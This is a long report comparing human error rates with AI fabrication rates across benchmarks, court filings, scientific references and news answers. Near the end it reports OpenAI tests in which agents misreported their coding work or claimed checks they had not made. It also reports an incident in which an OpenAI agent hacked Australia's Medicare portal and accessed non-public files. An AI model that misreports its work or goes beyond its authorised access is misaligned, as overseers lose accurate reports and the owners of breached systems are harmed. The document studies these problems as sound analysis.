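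Counting timing errors also makes a large difference in the review *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, where the median error rate was 32% with them and 9.7% without. Depending on how error is defined, the rate can approach 100%. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation* found at least one error in 98.8% of doses in three bone marrow transplant wards. It notes that only some studies count poor sterile technique as an error.

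Self-reports give much lower figures. Swedish pharmacies, which must report dispensing errors by law, reported about 15 per 100,000 items in December 2007, according to *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors*. The hospital's rate without timing errors was about 300 times higher. Under-reporting explains only part of that gap, because dispensing a medicine and giving it to a patient are different tasks. But staff can report only the errors that somebody notices, and direct observation consistently finds more errors than other methods. An organisation that compares an agent's audited output with its own incident reports will greatly overestimate how accurate its employees are.

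### Quoting sources

The closest human counterpart to an AI fabrication is a claim whose cited source does not support it. Researchers call this a quotation error, even if the author used no quotation marks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked a total of 32,074 quotations, mostly in peer-reviewed articles, against their sources. It estimates that 16.9% of quotations were wrong and that 8.0% had major errors, usually meaning that the source did not support the claim at all.

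One early study gives examples of major and minor errors. In the major error, some articles stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In the minor one, an article referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review instead of the original study. The claim may well be true in those cases, so the 8.0% is the better figure to compare with AI fabrication rates.

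Error rates vary widely around the average, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The average is also uncertain because some studies gave only the number of references, and an article may cite the same reference several times. For those studies, they estimated the number of quotations using an average of 1.56 per reference. The 22 studies adjusted this way had an error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the other 24. Without the adjustment, the rate for the 22 would be about 20%, so the adjustment may be too strong, and the true average could be nearer one in five than one in six.

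The same adjustment creates a false impression of progress. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a total error rate of 25.4%, but the new counting method gives 17.0% for the same 28 studies. The analysis of all 46 studies shows no improvement since the 1980s. Articles in prestigious journals had only slightly fewer errors.

These errors had survived the authors' own checks and, in most cases, peer review, so the rate in first drafts may be higher. They also tend to matter. In an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the article's message and only 5% were negligible. These studies mostly measure the misuse of real sources, but human authors have occasionally cited sources that do not exist. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a complaint about this that a former editor of the New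 England Journal of Medicine made long before AI could write references.

### What experience changes

Panko says that beginners usually make at most about twice as many errors as experts, a smaller gap than most people would expect. His main evidence is a table in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which compares workers with less and more than six months' experience. For step-by-step tasks under ideal conditions, the two groups have the same error rate. For tasks that require diagnosis and decisions, the handbook's baseline is an experienced worker under ideal conditions, and a beginner's error rate under the same conditions is twice as high. Under moderately high stress, the rate rises to five times the baseline for experienced workers and ten times for beginners. By these figures, an experienced worker under stress makes two and a half times as many errors on such tasks as a beginner under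 ideal conditions.

The handbook's values are partly expert judgement, but Panko cites five other studies, in fields such as typing and programming, with similar ratios. His own comparison of students is less conclusive than he suggests. Undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, business students with little spreadsheet experience 2.1%, and business students with at least 250 hours of experience 1.1%. Panko emphasises that the differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, too few to rule out a real difference.

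In a large vaccine trial in the Philippines, error rates in data entry took six to seven months to stabilise, according to *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial*. This fits the handbook's six-month boundary. Evidence conflicts on whether experience reduces errors in extracting data from research papers. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study in which people working alone had an error rate of about 30% whatever their experience, counting even small discrepancies. In pilot work for the same project, less experienced people made more errors.

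The two-to-one ratio probably applies only to people who know how to do the task. Before one of his experiments, Panko removed a question about capital purchases because most students could not answer it, and he excluded accounting and finance students because they knew too much. Someone who has never learned how depreciation works will get nearly every depreciation formula wrong, and the ratio does not cover those errors. Panko argues that each competent person has a minimum error rate that extra care reduces only modestly. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) makes the same argument about spreadsheets in financial reporting.

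A human baseline depends more on the task than on who performs it. Replacing a beginner with an expert might halve the error rate, while moving from typing data to extracting it from records raises the rate more than twentyfold.

### Why people underestimate their own errors

People who hear these figures often feel that they don't apply to them. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) had 80 students build a two-year income forecast for a small company, alone or in groups of three, and then estimate the chance that their own spreadsheet contained an error. Students working alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made errors. Groups estimated 13%, and 27% of them had made errors. The groups' estimates were closer mainly because the groups made fewer errors; their members were just as confident. When Panko later told one class the results and asked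 who thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised their hands.

One reason is that a wrong answer feels the same as a right one. Panko uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents. The correct answer is five cents, but they are as sure of theirs as they would be of a correct sum, so nothing prompts them to check. In one study, students solving statistical problems found many of their errors only because they paused to look back over their work without suspecting a mistake.

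People also know how many errors they have caught but not how many they have missed, so catching errors makes them more confident. Panko cites a simulator study in which ships' officers repeatedly steered too close to other vessels, avoided a collision each time, and became more confident in their skill. Skipping checks is immediately rewarding because people finish sooner and most errors cause no visible trouble. Overconfidence is worse on harder tasks, because accuracy drops but confidence barely does.

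Some errors survive for reasons other than overconfidence. When Powell and colleagues pointed out problems, some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had left it because the answer was correct or close enough.

Experienced people judge their own accuracy well only if they get regular, detailed feedback. Skilled bridge players judge theirs well because they see and analyse the result of each hand. Blackjack dealers handle just as many cards but have no reason to study the outcomes, and they judge their chances at blackjack no better than anyone else. Most office workers are more like the dealers, because the errors in their past reports are rarely counted.

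In a second experiment, Panko tried an easier substitute for feedback. He told some students what percentage of earlier students had made errors on the same task, which modestly reduced overconfidence and errors. A more thorough method is to have programmers log every error they make, and the totals usually shock them. Researchers who study errors can be just as surprised. The director of one project on how often drivers press the wrong pedal feared that it would happen too rarely to measure, but the team found that it happened about once an hour.

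## AI fabrication rates in controlled tests

Few organisations count their employees' errors, but AI developers and outside researchers constantly count those of AI models. They can ask a model thousands of questions in a day and have a second model grade the answers. The rates they report range from under 1% to about 70%, largely because the tests differ in what the model may look up and in what counts as one opportunity for error.

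### Questions answered from memory

In the simplest design, researchers write questions with short, known answers, switch off the model's search tools and compare each reply with an answer key. Each question counts as one opportunity for error. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,000 such questions, *SimpleQA Verified*. Most answers are easy to grade because about three fifths of the questions ask for a date, a person or a number, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. The answer key can still be wrong, in which case a model that answers correctly loses the point. Haas and colleagues started from an older OpenAI set that contained incorrect answers, repeated questions and a skewed mix of topics.

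Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of the questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 72.1% correctly. The rest include both wrong answers and questions the model declined to answer. Haas and colleagues also give Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 55.6, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted. The two figures imply that it got about 42 of every 100 questions wrong and declined to answer only about 4.

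*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of the same kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

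The current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. An AI grader labels each reply correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Most models score lower on the new version only because the questions are harder. Across 86 models, scores on the published and secret questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, so half-memorised answers don't seem to be a problem.

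### Abstention and the incentive to guess

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets six of them wrong. Its error rate is 6% per question and 10% per answer given. Artificial Analysis calculates a "hallucination rate" by dividing the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, on the reasoning that it should have declined to answer those. In this example, the rate is 6 out of 46, or 13%.

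The table applies the same arithmetic to two recent models. As of early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives both models' net scores (correct answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions), along with Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate and Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy. The other values follow from these, with some rounding.

| Per 100 questions | Worked example | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
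|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 6 | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or answered in part | 40 | 37 | 10 |
| Errors per question | 6% | 5% | 22% |
| Errors per answer given | 10% | 7% | 24% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 13% | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 48 | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, so its 69% hallucination rate does not mean that it invents most of its answers. It got about nine more questions right than Carbon and 17 more wrong. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

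A low hallucination rate can also be misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

The incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe comes from how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Over a hundred such questions, guessing adds 20 correct answers and 80 fabrications, but the fabrications don't lower the score.

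They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and the model with a 20% chance would lose 2.2 points on average by guessing. The net score in the table deducts one point per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. OpenAI has also called for scoring that rewards appropriate abstention.

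Test designers have adopted the idea only in part. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. Each extra error still raises the hallucination rate quickly, because the rate has a small denominator. For a model with Carbon's record, guessing improves the ranking only if the guess is at least about 58% likely to be right. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, has a further 10% of the weight. Models must state their confidence in each HLE-Diamond answer, but the ranking uses only the share they get right, so it doesn't penalize wild guesses.

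Better scoring would not settle how often a model should abstain, because people also want answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions answered from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The guessing argument also explains fabrication more convincingly when a model has never learned a fact than when the fact is in a document it has just been given.

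### Answers based on a supplied document

Employees seldom work from memory, so tests that supply a document are closer to the work people delegate. The researcher gives the model a document, asks for something such as a summary, and tells it to use only that document. A grader then compares the answer with the document. A statement that is true but absent from the document counts as an error.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes Google's benchmark suite, which includes a test of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model overall in December 2025, passed on 69.0% of answers, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Each answer counts as one opportunity for error, and it fails if any claim lacks support or if it doesn't properly address the request.

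The 31% failure rate is therefore compatible with a low error rate per claim. If every failure came from an unsupported claim and such claims occurred independently, the error rate per claim would be 1.8% for answers with 20 claims each and 3.6% for answers with ten.

Vectara, a company that sells search software, runs the best-known summary test, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists alongside AA-Omniscience. Models summarise documents, and a small specialised model judges whether each summary is consistent with its source, so each summary counts as one opportunity for error. The ranking can lag behind model releases. CodingFleet, a software vendor, listed ten models that were missing from Vectara's new dataset in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, and used an older version's score in place of another missing score.

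GDP.pdf, a test run by Artificial Analysis, uses a different method for longer documents. Models attempt 100 tasks five times each, working from 4,592 pages of professional documents. Experts have split the tasks into 1,275 criteria, nearly 13 per task, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one. The main score counts only answers that meet every criterion. A model that met 95% of the criteria, with its failures scattered at random, would pass on about half of its attempts.

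Even this strict test can miss fabrications. The judge checks the answer against one criterion at a time, without access to the document, so an invented detail that no criterion covers goes unnoticed.

### Long answers checked claim by claim

Researchers measure errors per claim by having a model answer realistic prompts at length, splitting each answer into separate factual claims and checking every claim against the web. An AI grader usually does the splitting and checking.

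AIgazine reports error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the subject of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI tested the model on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, using a grader with web access, and found that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of answers had at least one major error. On the same test, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 Thinking, with rates of 1.5% and 8.8% compared with 1.1% and 7.3%.

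The choice of predecessor changes how large the improvement looks. GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1 but only 27% fewer than GPT-5.

These rates are also far below the nearly 13% of GPT-4o and o3 claims that OpenAI found incorrect in its earlier test on ChatGPT traffic. Some of the difference may come from the test. In a later safety report, OpenAI warns that its datasets and graders change over time and that scores from different reports are generally not comparable.

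### Citations, legal work and medical records

An answer can be correct and still cite a source that does not support it. To find such errors, a checker must open every source, confirm that it exists and decide whether it supports the attached claim. Each citation counts as one opportunity for error. Baethge and Jergas's data on human authors come from this kind of check and show major errors in 8.0% of quotations, so checking AI citations the same way gives the most direct comparison.

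Many tests of AI agents don't check citations against their sources because doing so is slow. In AA-Briefcase, for example, agents complete 91 tasks from simulated business projects, and graders see the finished work but not the files it cites. Artificial Analysis tells the graders to judge a citation by whether it is present, specific and well formed, and not to fail it because they can't check the source. An invented reference of the kind that has turned up in court filings could therefore pass.

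Tests of web research often check only the final answer. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6 Astra got 91.5% right and Claude Opus 5 got 90.8% on BrowseComp, which poses questions that take persistent searching. These scores imply an error rate of about 9% per question on difficult searches, but they don't measure whether the pages a model cited supported its answer.

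Test designers in professional fields have begun to reject a whole piece of work for one fabrication. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Graders compare each document the agent writes with the source files, and one material fabrication reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. A lawyer might well reject a memo for one invented precedent. But the final score combines fabrications with omissions, so it can't be converted into a fabrication rate.

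MLCR-AA is a similar test of 60 questions about long, fragmented medical records. An answer passes if at least two of three AI judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. An answer can still pass if it includes a claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts.

Scores for medical advice are even less like error rates. On HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5. Graders award points against a list of desirable features, so Astra's missing 35 points include omissions and poor explanations as well as false statements. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI adjusts for length. Without that adjustment, Astra would have scored 68.2.

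### What developers report about their newest models

The announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably does not measure factual errors in general. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the text describes an evaluation of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities. Astra was three times less likely to err on that evaluation, which is about the ratio of the two benchmark rates.

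In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's reported rate also changed, from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and back to 4.2% by the next evening. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points. Noise of that size could nearly double a 4.2% rate or reduce it to almost zero. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the technical report doesn't give the number of test items.

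That report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a separate test of factual errors. OpenAI gave the new model conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. It counted how often the new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI cautions that the rates are much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations prone to error.

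Testing on past failures can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. Models don't make the same errors on every attempt, so even the old model would avoid some of the flagged mistakes if it tried again. The comparison is fair only if neither model being compared produced the original answers.

Some developers publish only relative improvements. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 9.5% or from 1% to about 0.5%. Someone deciding whether to delegate medical questions would need to know which.

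Agents can also fabricate accounts of their own work. In one test, OpenAI gave a model a task that normally needs web search, without the search tool, and counted how often its final message failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. Another test used coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as a false claim to have verified something. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra and misreported its coding work four times as often. These errors matter for delegation because a manager may rely on the agent's report to decide what to check.

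### From test rates to ordinary work

Comparing these rates directly with the human ones would usually make AI look worse than it is. Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions from AA-Omniscience, while an accountant's error rate on a spreadsheet includes the easy cells. Models in memory tests can't look anything up, but hospital staff who copy data from patient records have the records in front of them.

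Other features of the tests make AI look better. OpenAI reports each model's best score across reasoning settings, so an employee using the default may get worse results. Simulated conversations also lack the outdated files and unclear instructions of a real office.

Grading errors can make a measured rate too high or too low, and they matter most when the rate is low. Suppose that eight of 1,000 claims are false, and the grader rejects all eight but also wrongly rejects 1% of the true ones. It will reject about 18 claims, so the measured rate will be 1.8% instead of 0.8%. If the grader makes some of the same errors as the model, it will miss them and the measured rate will be too low. This is a realistic concern because different models' errors overlap.

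For ordinary work with documents, the most useful results are OpenAI's figure of 0.8% of claims, from prompts that resemble everyday use, and the 1.8% to 3.6% implied by Gemini 3 Pro's failures on supplied documents. Based on these, a reasonable working range is about 1% to 4% of claims. It leaves out the memory tests and the collections of known failures, which are poor guides to this kind of work. The range depends on an assumption about how many claims an answer contains. It also comes from models from late 2025, so the best current models may well do better.

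The same two tests give failure rates of 6% and 31% per answer, though the 6% counts only major errors. At the per-claim rates, a market report with 50 claims would contain between about half an error and two errors on average before anyone reviews it.

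## AI fabrications found in real use

Controlled tests measure a model's output before a user has checked it, whereas the errors in court filings and published papers depend on both the model and the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten references may look them up and delete the two that don't exist, or may paste in all ten. The same model would therefore lead to different error rates in careful and careless offices.

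### Court filings

The best-known record of invented court citations is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of nonexistent cases. An opponent's accusation alone does not qualify a case, although Charlotin includes some decisions that mention alleged AI use without confirming it. The database omits fake citations that no court noticed.

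The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Each entry is one court decision, however many fabrications it covers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), for example, two New York lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

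The database doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody records how many filings people prepare with AI. Charlotin logged 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026. If they came from 10,000 AI-assisted filings, the rate would be 3.8%, and if they came from a million, it would be 0.04%. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered, but nobody can check that from the count alone.

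It is also a poor guide to which countries or professions have the worst problem. Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, notes that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October came from the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases, so its total of 100 is not directly comparable. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, so a law firm deciding whether to delegate research would learn more from a count restricted to lawyers.

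The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Part of the fall may not be real, because some cases enter the database late. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to have been older. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as more late cases are added. Meanwhile, AI use in law is still rising. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of cases really is falling, the rate per AI-assisted filing is probably falling faster.

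### Invented references in scientific papers

Unlike the court database, scans of published papers include the total needed to calculate a rate. A program extracts every reference from a large collection of papers and looks it up, so researchers can divide the number of references not found by the number checked.

The largest scan, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The team searched for each title in two databases and found matches for 95.1% of them. It then used an AI model to remove references to non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the references still unmatched. Some real references still had no match, so the team took the unmatched rate in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as the background and counted only the excess as AI fabrication.

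By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology) and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). These three sites host preprints, which authors post before peer review. In PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles, the excess was 0.27%.

The method assumes that only AI raised the unmatched rate after 2022. A manual check supports this. Zhao and colleagues had students search for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share that didn't exist broadly agreed with the estimates.

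### The rate before AI

Papers contained untraceable references before people had AI to write with. *GhostCite* (2026) covers 2.2 million references from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. In every year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one reference that was untraceable or had seriously wrong details. At about 39 references per paper, that is roughly 0.03% of references, or one in 3,600. One 2022 paper cites an article in the proceedings of a 2021 conference, but the researchers searched the complete proceedings and didn't find it.

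In 2025 the share of affected papers rose to 1.61%. If the earlier average of 0.89% had continued, that baseline would account for more than half of the affected papers, so blaming AI for every bad reference in 2025 would more than double its apparent contribution.

Humans appear to produce provably invented references at a much lower rate. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, screened 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021 and confirmed 30 inventions in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. Thirteen were entirely fictitious, and the other 17 attached false details, including invented authors, to a real title. The team counted a reference as invented only if it contained something demonstrably false, so it may have missed some older inventions.

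### Misprints that look like inventions

A reference with no match in a database may be misprinted rather than invented. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". No article has that title, but it recognisably abbreviates the title of a real one about people with intellectual disabilities.

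Software causes some of these errors. *GhostCite* found the same wrong title for a machine-learning paper in 16 other papers, probably because of a citation button on a website that hosts conference papers. Denny and colleagues inspected 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the library's records. Of these, 229 were correct in the published paper and wrong only in the library's data, which had, for instance, split the surname Chesñevar in two. Another 188 were acceptable variants.

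Researchers have to check flagged references by hand because software also flags valid ones. Of the 2,530 references that software flagged for *GhostCite*, 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to non-academic sources, 136 had wrong details, and 603, fewer than a quarter, were untraceable.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking programs on 71 sound references and 33 problematic ones. Each program wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. The most sensitive program found 32 of the 33 problems but also flagged 36 sound references. If three references in a thousand are invented, a program with those rates would wrongly flag about 170 sound references for each invented one it caught. The test used only three documents, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a raw count of flags would clearly exaggerate the number of fabrications.

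### Rates per paper

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references at three conferences on language technology. The table gives the study's yearly rates, as reported in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), alongside the other studies' results. Each yearly rate is the share of papers with at least one nonexistent reference.

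| Papers | What counts | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and security conferences (*GhostCite*) | Untraceable references or seriously wrong details | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Language technology conferences (Sakai and colleagues) | Nonexistent references | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Biomedical articles (Topaz and colleagues) | Nonexistent references | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
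| Computing education (Denny and colleagues) | References with provably false details | None found (2021–2024) | 2.3% (2026, main symposium) |

The rise continued into early 2026, while the court count was falling. The two trends are compatible because many papers published in early 2026 were probably written with 2025 tools.

The two scans of biomedical articles found very different rates of fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues found 57 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, or about 0.014% of the references they checked. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for August 2025, almost 20 times as high. The main reason is probably that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which a nonexistent article would normally lack. The team also did not measure how many fabrications its filters missed, so its rate is best read as a minimum.

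Invented references make up a far smaller share of the references in published papers than of those supplied by models working alone. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they supplied. Authors find many of their references without AI and presumably remove some of the invented ones, but not everyone checks. In the *GhostCite* survey, 13 of 75 researchers who use AI said they cite papers it suggests without reading them.

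Experience seems to help people catch invented references. On arXiv, last-listed authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last-listed authors on comparable papers. Newcomers know less of the literature, so an invented title is harder for them to recognise. Most of the increase came from papers in which at most a tenth of the references were unmatched, so a typical affected paper looks normal.

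Invented references remain much rarer than the closest human error, which is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. Baethge and Jergas found major errors in 8.0% of quotations, about 20 times the excess rate of invented references on arXiv. Title searches can't detect these errors because the sources exist, so these scans can't show whether AI has made them more or less common.

Zhao and colleagues argue that fabrications are probably more common in government reports, clinical notes and company documents, which have no comparable index to check against. Errors there are certainly harder to find. But a reference is unusually hard to recall, since the title, authors and year all have to be right, so the error rate for references may not apply to other claims.

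### Answers about the news

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The study covered 18 countries and 14 languages. Each answer counted as one opportunity for error. No user had checked the answers first, so the results reflect the tools' performance alone.

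AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems appeared in 20%. The last figure is the closest of the three to a fabrication rate, but it includes outdated information as well as invented details.

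Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If all four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The EBU reports some improvement since an earlier BBC study. It does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026, so the results describe products more than a year old. The study also has no human baseline, which would require journalists to answer the same questions under the same conditions.

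A newsroom's own use of AI is closer to the court cases, because a professional handles the tool's output before the reader sees it. The New York Times presented an AI-generated summary of Pierre Poilievre's views as a remark he had made, according to the correction that Willison quotes.

### Damage from an agent's actions

An agent can do harm by acting, whereas an invented reference usually does harm only when somebody relies on it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government revealed the breach in September. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese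 called the hack unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, about the company's slow disclosure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) covers emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

A count of false claims would not include this event, because the agent's error was an action. A test that records actions would probably still miss an event this rare. Suppose an agent makes a $50 mistake in 2% of its tasks and a $1 million mistake in one task in 100,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of including the $1 million mistake, and a 95% chance would require about 300,000 tasks. The rare mistake costs an average of $10 per task, compared with $1 for the small ones, but it raises the error rate only from 2% to 2.001%.

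Incident reports show that such events happen, but they have the same weakness as the court database. Without knowing how many tasks agents carried out, nobody can turn the reports into a rate.

Human error rates also don't show rare, large losses. The largest error in Powell and colleagues' audit of 25 spreadsheets exceeded $100 million, but leaving out that spreadsheet would barely have changed the error rate.

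## Humans and AI tested on the same tasks

Separate studies seldom count the same things as errors, and a low error rate can still include a rare error that costs millions. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving people and AI systems the same work, grading it the same way and recording the size of each error. The results so far depend heavily on the task, the participants and the age of the model.

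### Average error rates

A person extracted data from medical reports much more accurately than AI in *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026). A research assistant and three language models read 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, and filled in 185 database fields for each report. The researchers compared every field with double-checked answers from an ultrasound expert. The assistant got 1.6% of fields wrong, or about three per report. The best model, gpt-oss:20b, got 14.0% wrong, or about 26 per report.

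The assistant's error rate is a quarter of the 6.57% that Garza and colleagues found for extraction from medical records. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because a field counted as correct if both the answer and the reference marked it as not mentioned. A single report is unlikely to mention everything on a 185-field form, so the assistant and the models probably all got many fields right just by marking them as not mentioned.

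All three models were small enough to run on one personal computer, because the researchers wanted a system that never sends patient data elsewhere. The result is therefore most relevant to hospitals with the same restriction, and larger models may do much better.

People also did better than agents in a broader comparison. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 professionals through the freelance website Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. Programs checked the work at several stages, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'.

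The agents were much faster and cheaper, though. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands with Claude cost $2.39. Even if a person had to redo half of the agent's tasks, the average cost would be about $15 per task, leaving about $10 of savings to pay for identifying the tasks that need redoing.

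About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools, so the human results include some work done with AI. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people who used none. Those who left the whole task to AI took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to check and debug its work.

AI makes fewer errors than people on some tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to paid online participants and to ChatGPT 3.5. The participants got 33% wrong, while even ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, got only 18% wrong. GPT-5.2 also outscored people in Studdiford and Lupyan's test of everyday scenarios. Both tests used short questions, and the mathematics participants were not specialists. The research assistant and the freelancers were doing the kind of work they do for a living,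 so they are a better baseline for a company that would otherwise give the job to an employee.

### Spread and size of errors

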